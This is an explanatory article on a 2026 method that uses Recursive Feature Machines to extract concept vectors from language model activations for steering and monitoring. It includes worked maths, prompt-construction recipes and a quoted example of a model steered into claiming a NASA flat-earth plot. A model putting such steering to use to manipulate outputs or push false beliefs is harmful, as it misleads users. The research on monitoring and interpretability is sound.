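# Extracting and steering the internal concepts of AI models with Recursive Feature Machines

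## What was reported in February 2026, and what is needed to follow it

On 19 February 2026 the journal *Science* published "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", by Daniel Beaglehole and Mikhail Belkin of the University of California San Diego, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of MIT and the Broad Institute, and Enric Boix-Adserà of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. They describe a way to find concept vectors in a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A concept vector is the pattern of numbers inside the model that goes with a chosen concept, such as fear of marriage or poetic English. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers while it runs pushes the output towards the concept, and subtracting it pushes the output away. Researchers call this steering. A program can also estimate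 whether the concept is present in a text by measuring how strongly the model's internal numbers line up with the vector.

MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes one of the team's examples. The researchers took a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and extracted a vector for "conspiracy theorist". They added the vector and asked the model to explain the origins of the Blue Marble, the photograph of the whole Earth from the Apollo 17 mission. The model answered in the tone of a conspiracy theorist. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* describes what appears to be the same answer, which claimed that the image was part of a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat. The researchers had not retrained the model. MIT News writes of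 manipulating "connections" inside it, which is a little misleading, because adding the vector changes the numbers flowing through the connections but not the connections themselves (the weights that training sets).

The team tried the method on 512 concepts in five classes: fears (of marriage, of insects, of buttons), experts (a medievalist, a social influencer), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), fondness for a place (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reuses this list and puts each class at roughly a hundred entries. Entries within a class have the same form; fear of insects, for example, differs from fear of buttons by one noun. So the 512 look more like five kinds of concept, each tried many times, than like 512 independent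 tests of whether the method is "universal", the word used in the title. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, also reports steering models towards concepts outside these classes, including programming languages, science subjects, Shakespearean English and particular star ratings in product reviews.

According to UC San Diego, the method needs fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute per concept on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor made by Nvidia. The example in MIT News uses 100 prompts that relate to conspiracies and 100 that do not, and the first version of the paper mentions as few as 64 labelled prompts. Whoever steers the model must also find how much of the vector to add, which varies by concept and by model.

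As of the May 2025 revision, the experiments covered ordinary language models, vision-language models and reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer), with 8 to 90 billion parameters. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The method has to read and change a model's internal numbers, so the researchers could not test it on closed commercial models such as Claude.

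Two further claims drew attention. The first is that vectors carry over between human languages. ScienceBlog's *Peeking Inside the Secret Lives of AI Chatbots* reports that the "conspiracy theorist" vector, learned entirely from English data, also worked in Chinese. In a separate result, the team steered a model to reply in Hindi instead of English. The second claim is that newer and larger models were easier to steer. ScienceBlog's figures address only the comparison between newer and older models. About 80% of the concepts worked on Meta's Llama 3.3 and about 63% on the older Llama 3.1, both with 70 billion parameters.

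### From a prompt to a table of numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and the lists then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block takes in one list per token and puts out a new list of the same length for each. These output lists are the model's activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran early steering experiments on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model whose activations each have 1,600 numbers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 blocks, so a 20-token prompt produces 640 activations before the first word of the reply exists.

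Beaglehole and colleagues write the whole process in one line:

$$A_1 = E(X), \qquad A_\ell = B_\ell(A_{\ell-1}) \ \text{ for } \ell = 2, \dots, L, \qquad f(X) = R(A_L)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt as a sequence of tokens, $E$ is the embedding layer and $B_\ell$ is a block. $A_\ell$ is a table of activations with one row per token. The readout layer $R$ turns the last row of the last table into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

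Each block starts with an attention step, which gives each token's activation a weighted mix of information from the other tokens. Then a small network transforms each token's activation separately. Both steps add their result to what came in, as the equations in Davarmanesh and colleagues show. An activation is therefore a running total of contributions from earlier blocks, and steering adds one more, the concept vector.

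Attention in these models also lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt.

### Concepts as directions

Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 1,600 numbers fix a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same arithmetic applies. A direction in it is a fixed set of changes to those numbers, such as raising the first somewhat, lowering the second somewhat, and so on down the list.

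In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, the concept vector for poetic English might be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. For an activation of (3, 1), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. This sum, the projection, measures how far the activation extends in the concept's direction. Monitoring relies on projections like this one. Steering adds the concept vector to the activation after multiplying it by a number called the control coefficient. With a coefficient of two, the activation becomes (4.2, 2.6) and its projection rises by exactly two, to 4.6. A negative coefficient would lower the projection and suppress the concept.

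Real activations have projections on many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the Matterhorn as an example. An input about the mountain produces an activation that scores high along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak", and possibly along one for "Matterhorn" itself.

The idea that models store concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, states it in the usual terms, as the claim that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. The evidence it lists includes a "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark found in 2023. A simple predictor could use this direction to separate true statements from false ones across varied topics.

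People mean several things by the hypothesis, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sets out three forms of it from a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues:

- Subspace: pairs of words that differ in one concept all differ along the same line, so that the step from "king" to "queen" runs parallel to the step from "actor" to "actress".
- Measurement: a linear probe can detect the concept. A probe is a small predictor trained on activations, and a linear one multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
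- Intervention: adding a steering vector changes the concept in the output.

Park and colleagues showed that the three coincide, but this result depends on choosing a suitable inner product, meaning a way of measuring lengths and angles in the space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that a vector for pushing activations and a vector for reading them are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. They argue this because the two vectors change differently when the activations change units. If we multiply the first number of every activation by ten, a pushing vector needs a first entry ten times as large to achieve the same push, while a probe needs a first weight one tenth as large to give the same reading. In general, if a matrix $A$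 converts the old activations into the new ones, a pushing vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$.

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction that imitates its effect. Suppose that poetic text raises the first and second numbers of an activation by one each, but the second also varies widely for unrelated reasons. A good probe would rely on the first number and mostly ignore the second because of that variation, while a push that imitates the effect of poetic text has to raise both.

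Beaglehole and colleagues use the same vector to detect a concept and to steer the model. They extract it from a Recursive Feature Machine, a predictor trained to recognise the concept, and then add it to the model's activations. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this will steer the model. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a vector will steer, and claims about steering have to be judged by the steering experiments.

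Some concepts do not lie on a line. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and Yao and colleagues cite them as a case where no single direction is enough. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, concludes from the days of the week that adding a vector works when a concept lies on a straight line in the model's activations, but that it is better to steer along the curve when the arrangement is curved. Fears and moods are probably easier cases than weekdays, since they come in degrees and do not loop.

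A space of 1,600 dimensions has at most 1,600 directions at exact right angles to one another, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) summarises, networks fit in the extra concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles, which causes some interference between them. If so, steering towards poetic English also slightly shifts the projections on other concepts, and a larger control coefficient shifts them more.

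*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a partial explanation of why language models would represent concepts linearly. Using a simplified mathematical model in which hidden concepts generate text, it proves that two ordinary features of training together favour linear representations: the goal of predicting the next token, and the tendencies of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps. The proof applies to the simplified model, and harder cases remain. ScienceBlog reports that Radhakrishnan and colleagues concede they cannot explain why adding one vector should be enough to move a model from English to Hindi. Translation is a complicated mapping, and there is no obvious reason why a single direction should be able to represent it.

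### Steering before 2026

Researchers were doing arithmetic on the internal vectors of neural networks well before chatbots. Turner and colleagues trace the practice to word2vec, a 2013 program that gave each word one fixed vector. Adding and subtracting these vectors captured some analogies. They also point to image generators from around 2016, where a shift along one direction added a smile to a face. A 2022 attempt to steer language models required a separate optimisation for each steering vector.

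Turner and colleagues computed the vector by subtraction instead of optimisation. They ran a model on a pair of short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and took the difference. Then they multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it to the activations at the same layer while the model processed another prompt. Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. One pair of prompts was enough to produce a vector, but "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and the vector includes those other differences because there are no other pairs to average them out.

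Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named this kind of work in *Representation Engineering* and set out a research programme for it. They divided it into reading concepts from activations and controlling those concepts. They contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up through individual neurons and the circuits they form. Working from the top down, they looked for patterns across whole populations of neurons and did not analyse the underlying circuits. Their targets included honesty, emotion and power-seeking. On TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that invite popular misconceptions, their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

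The general public first encountered steering in May 2024, when the AI company Anthropic put a modified version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's researchers had found millions of "features" in the model, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular things in text or images. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned up its strength, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge, whatever the question (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). Software developer Simon Willison asked the model for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

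Belkin and Radhakrishnan came to the subject from research on how neural networks learn which aspects of their input matter. In 2024 they led a paper in *Science*, with Beaglehole among the co-authors, on Recursive Feature Machines. These are prediction algorithms that make explicit a mechanism that, by their account, neural networks use implicitly. "Aggregate and conquer", which appeared in February 2025, applied the algorithm to the activations of language models and focused mainly on detection. The title refers to combining predictors from many layers, and they tested the combination on seven benchmarks for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), toxicity, harmful content and untruthful text. The revision of May 2025 took the title that *Science* later printed. It reported steering for the 512 concepts on three Llama models, and it included the 90-billion-parameter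 vision-language model behind the Blue Marble example.

### Bait and a big net

Anthropic's researchers found the bridge feature by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into a very large number of features without any labels, and then working out what the features responded to. Beaglehole and colleagues instead name the concept first, collect prompts with and without it, and compute a vector that separates the two groups.

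Radhakrishnan compares the unlabelled approach to fishing for a single species with a big net, which brings in a large catch that somebody has to sort. "Instead, we're going in with bait for the right species of fish," MIT News quotes him as saying. The comparison is fair for someone who already knows which concept to steer, and outside evidence supports it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, and found that even simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders.

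The divide between methods that look for chosen concepts and methods that work without labels is not sharp. Zou and colleagues mostly worked without labels, but they still looked for named concepts by giving the model a text and asking it to consider the amount of, say, honesty in it. Methods that don't start from a chosen concept can also find something nobody was looking for. Anthropic's researchers did not need to suspect in advance that the model had a feature for a particular bridge.

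The algorithm will return a vector that separates any two groups of prompts, even if they differ in something other than the concept the researcher had in mind. If every prompt in one group begins by telling the model to speak as someone afraid of marriage, the vector may capture the fear, the act of playing a role, or a mix of the two. The result therefore depends heavily on how the researcher writes the prompts and what the algorithm does with them.

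## Computing a concept vector from labelled prompts

To compute a concept vector for fear of marriage, a researcher writes two sets of prompts, runs them through the language model once and saves some of the activations. The researcher then fits a predictor that guesses from an activation which set its prompt came from. Fitting the predictor also produces the concept vector.

### Writing the two sets

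The prompts for the 512 concepts use general statements such as "Life is what you make it" and "Truth is objective". Davarmanesh and colleagues reuse 400 of these statements from the original training data. Each prompt consists of the question "What are your thoughts on the following statement?" followed by one statement. For fear of marriage, they put "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" in front of half the prompts. These 200 prompts get the label 1, and the other 200 get the label 0. For fear of buttons, they keep the same statements and replace "marriage" with "buttons" in the prefix.

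The two halves contain different statements, so one may include a remark about money and the other a remark about morality. The method relies on such differences averaging out over the 200 prompts in each half. Turner and colleagues instead subtracted one prompt from a matching one. The first version of the Beaglehole paper describes not needing matched pairs as an advantage, since real text rarely comes in pairs.

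That version also built prompts in other ways. For poetic English, OpenAI's o1 model rewrote 100 ordinary sentences as poetry. Each prompt asked for a sentence to be "translated" and included the first half of the answer, in poetic English for label 1 and in plain English for label 0. The label 1 prompts therefore break off in the middle of a poetic sentence, where the activations must carry information about how to continue it. The team computed the JavaScript vector from half-finished programs in the same way. To separate Isaac Newton from the American footballer Cam Newton, they took sentences from the two Wikipedia articles. They remark that real text sometimes worked better than invented text.

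The 64 prompts in the first version, the 200 that MIT News describes and the 400 here come from different experiments, so they do not conflict. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, used 50 to 200 prompts per task, half with the concept and half without. For C++, for instance, half the prompts asked for a solution in C++ and half for one in Python.

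These sets are all small. An activation in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 4,096 numbers, about ten for every prompt in the largest set. With that many numbers to weight, a linear predictor can almost always reproduce the labels of 400 prompts exactly, even if the labels are random. Perfect separation of the training prompts is therefore no evidence that a vector represents anything.

More prompts of the same kind do not seem to help much. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried 1,200 prompts instead of 400 on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. With yes-or-no labels, the steering success rate went from 83.0% to 83.4% on Llama 3.1 and from 74.7% to 72.1% on Llama 3.3. They describe this as a loss of performance, but performance fell only on Llama 3.3. They suspect the labels are the cause, because every prompt with the prefix gets a 1, no matter how little the prefix affects the answer.

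### What a mismatch between the sets does

*Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which extracts a vector for secure program code, recommends using samples that differ only in the chosen concept, because otherwise the vector may also trigger several unwanted concepts. For example, if all the prompts with label 1 were about nervous brides and all the prompts with label 0 were about the weather, the predictor could succeed by detecting weddings, and the resulting vector might make a model talk cheerfully about weddings.

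The general statements avoid the wedding problem, but only half of the prompts contain the instruction to play a role. This prefix also lengthens those prompts, so their closing tokens sit several positions later, and activations carry information about position. Davarmanesh and colleagues suggest that two sets of activations can differ because of position rather than the concept.

A prefix on both halves would remove most of this. The honesty prompts that Beaglehole and colleagues took from Zou and colleagues work that way. Each is an instruction to pretend to be a certain kind of person making statements about the world, and only the word "honest" or "untruthful" changes. For marriage, the other half could begin with "Personify someone who is calm about marriage". But then the vector would run from calm to fear, and subtracting it might produce a serene model instead of an ordinary one,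 because the choice of comparison set is part of the definition of the concept.

Careful wording cannot remove the mismatch between the prompts about the two Newtons, because the subject always changes with the person. Sentences about Isaac Newton concern physics and seventeenth-century England, while sentences about Cam Newton concern American football. When the researchers steered Llama towards Cam Newton with vectors from two of the simpler extractors, one answer credited him with winning championships with the Los Angeles Lakers, a basketball team, and another with inventing baseball. Those vectors seem to represent American sport in general more than one footballer. The RFM vector, computed from the same sentences, produced the right sport and team.

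The forum post *Control Vectors as Dispositional Traits* proposes checking whether a vector for honesty really represents feigned honesty by computing a second vector from prompts for feigned honesty and comparing the two. If both vectors have length one, the projection of one onto the other is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A value near 1 would mean that the prompts had failed to separate the two traits, but it would not show which trait the vector represents. Two sets of prompts with the same flaw, such as a prefix added only to prompts with one label, would also produce similar vectors for that reason alone.

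### One activation per prompt at every block

Each prompt goes through the model once, and the model does not have to write a reply. At every block, the software saves the activation of a single token. This is usually the last token or one close to it, and the choice matters a great deal.

With 400 prompts and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this gives 32 tables, one per block, each with 400 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row is paired with its prompt's label. Each block gets its own predictor and concept vector, because the direction associated with fear of marriage after the fifth block may differ from the one after the twenty-fifth. The calculation is the same for every block, so explaining it for one is enough.

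### Predicting a label from similar activations

The Recursive Feature Machine repeatedly fits a predictor, finds the input directions the predictor depends on, and gives those directions more weight in the next fit. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that the algorithm was not originally meant for finding concept vectors.

The predictor works from similarity. A function called a kernel takes two activations and returns a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how alike they are. Davarmanesh and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues both use the Laplace kernel, and the latter say that they follow the *Science* paper in this:

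$$K_M(x,z) = e^{-r/L}, \qquad \text{where } r^2 = (x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)$$

Here $x$ and $z$ are two activations, and $x-z$ is the list of differences between their matching numbers. $M$ is a matrix, in this case 4,096 by 4,096, that sets how much a difference in each direction counts. In the first round $M$ is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, so $r$ is the ordinary distance between $x$ and $z$. The bandwidth $L$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With $L = 1$, identical activations have a similarity of 1, activations one unit apart have 0.37, and activations two units apart have 0.14.

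To predict the label of a new activation, kernel ridge regression adds up its similarities to all the training activations, each multiplied by a coefficient:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K_M(x_i, x), \qquad \alpha = \big(K + \lambda I\big)^{-1} y$$

The $x_i$ are the $n$ training activations, and $y$ lists their labels. $K$ is the table of similarities between every pair of training activations, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula on the right gives the coefficients $\alpha$ in one step, by solving $n$ equations with $n$ unknowns. If $\lambda$ is zero, the predictor reproduces the training labels exactly, including any noise in them. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients small and lets the predictor fit the labels less exactly, which usually improves its predictions on new prompts.

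For example, suppose there are only two training prompts and each activation is a single number, 0 for the prompt with label 0 and 1 for the prompt with label 1. Let $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The similarity between the two activations is 0.37, and solving the equations gives coefficients of about −0.43 for the prompt at 0 and 1.16 for the prompt at 1. The prediction then equals the label at both points. Halfway between them, the similarity to each point is 0.61, so the prediction is (1.16 − 0.43) × 0.61, or about 0.44. Far from both points, the prediction approaches zero because both similarities do.

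That last property makes the predictor nonlinear, so it can rise, level off and fall again, whereas a linear predictor that rises between 0 and 1 keeps rising.

In the first version of the paper, the team set aside a fifth of the training prompts to choose among six values of the bandwidth $L$ and five of $\lambda$. They left out the constant term usual in regressions because they found that it made the vectors worse at steering. Checking on prompts outside the training set guards against the coin-toss problem. But accuracy on those prompts is a weak guide to which vector will steer best, because it is easy to tell whether a prompt began with an instruction about marriage. Hsu and colleagues found that even a random direction, at the block where it performed best, separated unseen prompts with about 90% accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B.

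### From slopes to a direction

The fitted predictor assigns a value to every possible activation. At each training activation $x$, the algorithm computes the predictor's gradient, written $\nabla f(x)$. The gradient is a list of 4,096 numbers, each giving the rate at which the prediction changes if the matching number in the activation rises slightly. The algorithm computes these gradients from the small predictor, without involving the language model.

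Let $g_i$ be the gradient at the activation of training prompt $i$. The average gradient outer product combines all $n$ of these gradients:

$$M = \frac{g_1 g_1^\top + g_2 g_2^\top + \dots + g_n g_n^\top}{n}$$

The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a table of the products of each entry in the column with each entry in the row.

Take activations with two numbers and three training prompts, with gradients (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). At all three prompts the prediction rises by two for each unit of the first number. Raising the second number has no effect at the first prompt, raises the prediction at the second and lowers it at the third. The three tables and their average are

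$$M = \frac{1}{3}\left[\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&\tfrac{2}{3}\end{pmatrix}$$

The 4 is the average squared slope along the first number, and the 2/3 is the average squared slope along the second. Without squaring, the slopes of 1 and −1 would cancel, and the second number would seem to have no influence.

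The same table gives the average squared slope in any other direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the slope along $v$ at prompt $i$ is $g_i^\top v$, and averaging the squares over all prompts gives $v^\top M v$. For (0.6, 0.8) this is 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × 2/3, or about 1.87. The largest possible average is 4, along (1, 0). The direction with the largest average is the top eigenvector of $M$, and that average is its eigenvalue. The concept vector is the top eigenvector from the final round.

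*CAPYBARA*, a 2026 method from biology that also uses Recursive Feature Machines, describes $M$ as the covariance matrix of the gradients, and so does the first version of the Beaglehole paper. This is slightly loose, because a covariance matrix is normally computed after subtracting the average, and $M$ is not. In the example, the average gradient is (2, 0). Subtracting it would leave (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the top eigenvector would be (0, 1), which is wrong because it discards the only effect shared by all three prompts.

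*CAPYBARA* predicts how strongly human blood samples react to one virus variant from their reactions to others. Each coordinate is a variant, so biologists can use the largest diagonal entries of $M$ to choose which variants to measure. A single coordinate of a language model's activation seldom has a clear meaning, so the steering work instead uses eigenvectors, which can mix thousands of coordinates.

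### Repeating the fit with the new distances

In the recursive step, the algorithm puts the new $M$ into the kernel and fits the predictor again. In the example, the distance between two activations that differ by one unit in the first number rises from 1 to $\sqrt{4} = 2$. For two that differ by one unit in the second number, it falls from 1 to $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. With $L = 1$, the first pair's similarity falls from 0.37 to 0.14, and the second pair's rises from 0.37 to 0.44. A program can get the same result by multiplying the first number of every activation by 2 and the second by 0.82, then using ordinary distance.

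The second predictor's output can therefore change sharply with the first number but changes little with the second. This should reduce the effect of irrelevant differences between prompts, such as whether a statement was about money or about truth.

The formula for the gradient shows why the effect builds up over several rounds. For the Laplace kernel it is

$$\nabla f(x) = -\frac{1}{L}\; M \sum_i \alpha_i\, K_M(x_i,x)\, \frac{x - x_i}{r_i}$$

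where $r_i$ is the distance between $x$ and $x_i$ as measured with $M$. (A term with $x = x_i$ has no defined slope, because the kernel comes to a sharp point there, and programs leave it out.) The current $M$ stands in front of the sum and multiplies every gradient, and the next $M$ is made of products of two gradients. If nothing else changed between rounds, the entries 4 and 2/3 would become 4³ = 64 and (2/3)³, about 0.3. The ratio between them would go from 6 to 216. Other terms do change, so real numbers will differ, but the tendency is to concentrate on a few directions quickly.

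This also means that an early mistake is hard to undo. If a direction has zero weight in $M$, every later gradient is zero there too, so the direction can't come back. The first version of the paper ran eight rounds at each block. Hsu and colleagues tune the number of rounds along with other settings.

After the last round, steering uses only the top eigenvector, and the predictor and its coefficients are no longer needed. For detection, the team sometimes kept two or three eigenvectors.

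The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. If (1, 0) has the highest average squared slope, so does (−1, 0). With the wrong sign, a positive control coefficient would make the model's responses more favourable to marriage. The software therefore projects every training activation onto the vector, correlates the projections with the labels, and reverses the vector if the correlation is negative. Larger projections then tend to go with the label 1, and adding the vector should strengthen the concept.

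### Four simpler ways to get a vector

Beaglehole and colleagues compared RFM with four older extractors that use the same activations and labels. A hypothetical example with four prompts shows how the methods differ. The two prompts with the concept have activations (1, 10) and (1, −4), and the two without it have (0, 2) and (0, −2). The first number always matches the label, while the second varies even among prompts with the same label.

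Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept, here (0, 0), from the average with it, here (1, 3). Scaling the result to length one gives (0.32, 0.95), which points mostly along the erratic second number.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, pairs each prompt that has the concept with one that lacks it, subtracts one from the other, and finds the direction in which the differences extend furthest. Pairing the prompts in the order given gives the differences (1, 8) and (1, −2) and a vector of about (0.09, 1.00), which is worse still. PCA usually subtracts the average difference first, which would remove the shift that all pairs share. The first version of the paper avoids this by reversing the sign of each difference at random, so that the average is already near zero.

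Linear regression finds one weight per number such that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the label. On these four prompts, the weights (1, 0) fit perfectly. Logistic regression passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. If it penalises large weights only lightly, its weights also point almost exactly along (1, 0). For both methods, the concept vector is the weight vector scaled to length one. Davarmanesh and colleagues fix the vector's sign by correlation for all four extractors, as for RFM.

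The example puts difference in means at a disadvantage because it has only two prompts on each side. With 200 on each side, chance variation in the averages would be about ten times smaller. If the second number does rise with the concept, even erratically, difference in means keeps that rise, while the regressions mostly discard it. Difference in means may then give the better vector for steering, as in the earlier example of poetic text.

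RFM has an advantage over linear regression when the label is not a linear function of the activation. Suppose a concept is fully present once the first number reaches 1, and higher values add nothing. A prompt without the concept has activation (0, 0), and two prompts with it have (1, 0) and (10, 3). Linear regression needs a weight of 1 on the first number to get the second prompt right. The third prompt would then score 10 instead of 1, so the regression puts a weight of −3 on the second number to cancel the excess. Its vector, (0.32, −0.95), therefore consists mostly of this correction. The kernel predictor can level off instead. With $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, RFM's top eigenvector after one round is (1, 0) to two decimal places.

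A more extreme case would be a concept in the middle of a scale, such as lukewarm reviews labelled 1 when both scathing and enthusiastic reviews are labelled 0. If the scathing and enthusiastic reviews balance, the average activation is the same with and without the concept, so the difference in means is zero. Both regressions also return zero weights. PCA finds the right direction only if the differences are largest along it. RFM finds it because the prediction falls on both sides of the middle, and squaring the two slopes prevents them from cancelling.

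But this success is of little use for steering. The correlation that should determine the vector's sign is zero. Adding the vector would make a review more enthusiastic and subtracting it would make it more scathing, so neither would make it lukewarm.

The first version of the paper describes another case that favours RFM, where the label depends on several directions at once. $M$ then has several large eigenvalues, while a linear predictor can return only one direction. This again helps mostly with detection, because steering towards a single concept uses only the top eigenvector. The theoretical case for RFM is therefore stronger for detection than for steering, and its lead over difference in means in steering tests is uneven.

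### Star ratings in place of yes or no

Kernel ridge regression can use labels other than 0 and 1. In the first version of the paper, the team gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B (a Google model) Amazon reviews of appliances and asked for a rating out of five. Each prompt's label was the customer's actual star rating. RFM learned to predict these ratings from the activations, and the top eigenvector served as the sentiment vector.

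Difference in means and PCA cannot use a three-star review, because both need two groups. Linear regression can use star ratings directly. The first version lists logistic regression among the methods restricted to two classes, but Davarmanesh and colleagues say that it adapts easily to graded labels. Logistic regression can use star ratings if they are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the range of its output, so three stars would become 0.5.

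To test the vector, the team had o1 list 100 things to review, then prompted the models to review an "average" example of each. As the control coefficient increased from its lowest value to its highest, the average rating went from very negative, through mildly negative and mildly positive, to very positive. Steered reviews also stayed on their subject. Llama panned a Harry Potter film and praised a student's poor homework, so the vector must represent something broader than complaints about appliances.

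The result supports the idea that sentiment lies on a continuous scale inside these models. It is weaker evidence that the graded labels were necessary, because a vector trained only on one-star and five-star reviews might also produce lukewarm reviews at an intermediate coefficient. The experiment did not test this.

Other researchers have also read graded quantities from activations. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses RFM vectors to give sentences continuous scores for environmental, social and governance content, the three criteria investors use to judge a company's conduct. It cites a 2024 study by Gurnee and Tegmark in which probes recovered places and times from a model without changing its weights.

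### Why it takes less than a minute

Extracting a concept vector takes one forward pass through the model per prompt and no backward passes. Most ways of changing a language model's behaviour involve training it, which means repeatedly running text forwards through the model and corrections backwards. The prompts used for extraction are a few dozen tokens long, and the model generates no text, so processing 400 of them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes seconds on an A100.

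The RFM calculations are small by comparison. Solving for $\alpha$ means solving one equation per training prompt, so the size of the language model hardly matters. With the settings in the first version, there are 30 combinations of bandwidth and $\lambda$, eight rounds and 32 blocks. Trying every combination at every block takes 7,680 fits, but each has only a few hundred unknowns, and a graphics processor can solve a system that size in about a millisecond. The table $M$ has almost 17 million entries, but it is an average of 400 outer products. It therefore has at most 400 eigenvalues above zero, and a program can get the top eigenvector from a table of 400 rows and columns.

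Labelling the prompts also takes little work. Hsu and colleagues point out that each prompt needs a single label, whereas fine-tuning (further training on examples) needs a full written answer for each one. In the fear-of-marriage recipe, nobody has to label the prompts by hand, since whoever adds the prefix knows which prompts have it. For a new concept, the researcher only has to write one new sentence, and could reuse the saved activations of the 200 prompts without a prefix.

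The language model still has to fit in memory. In the first version's experiments, models with 8 or 9 billion parameters ran on one A40 or A100, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 needed two to three nodes with Nvidia's larger GH200 chips. The time of under a minute on a single A100 presumably applies to the smaller models or to a compressed copy of a large one.

It also leaves out the search for a control coefficient, which involves generating and grading text at many values. Hsu and colleagues found that this search took an average of 3,910 seconds per task for Llama 3.1 8B, a little over an hour.

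## Adding the vector while the model runs

To steer a model, a program runs it as usual but changes the activations after each steered block. In the notation of the earlier equations, block $B_\ell$ produces the table $A_\ell$, with one row per token. Before the next block takes in the table, the program makes the replacement

$$A_\ell \;\leftarrow\; A_\ell + \varepsilon\, c_\ell$$

where $c_\ell$ is that block's concept vector and $\varepsilon$ is the control coefficient. The program adds the same list of numbers, $\varepsilon c_\ell$, to every row, and it does so again for each new token the model writes. In most of the first version's experiments, Beaglehole and colleagues steered every block with a single value of $\varepsilon$, although for some concepts they left some blocks out.

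In the toy model, the concept vector for poetic English is (0.6, 0.8). If the two tokens of a short prompt have activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), then with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the program adds (0.3, 0.4) to both, which gives (3.3, 1.4) and (1.3, 2.4). Their projections on the concept vector rise from 2.6 and 2.2 to 3.1 and 2.7. With $\varepsilon = -0.5$, the activations become (2.7, 0.6) and (0.7, 1.6), and the projections fall to 2.1 and 1.7. In both cases the difference between the two activations is still (2, −1), so the next block can still distinguish the tokens. This helps explain how a steered model can answer the question in the prompt in verse.

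The additions accumulate from block to block because each block adds its result to the running total it receives. Over 32 blocks with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the total shift would be 16 if all the concept vectors pointed the same way, and about 2.8 if they were all at right angles to each other. Later blocks also process the shifted total and may strengthen or weaken the shift. The effect of a given $\varepsilon$ is therefore hard to predict.

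### Choosing the control coefficient

Researchers therefore find $\varepsilon$ by trial. They generate text at several values, grade it (usually with a judge model), and keep the value with the best grades. For the two Newtons, the first version of the paper tested values from 0.3 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. For poetic English, it tested values from 0.4 to 0.8, and its sample poems use 0.6.

These values do not carry over to other models. To change the language of an answer, the team searched coefficients between 0.2 and 0.7 on Llama 3.1 8B but between 4 and 9 on Gemma 2 9B, probably because Gemma's activations contain larger numbers. Every concept vector has length one, so the same coefficient changes a large activation proportionally much less than a small one.

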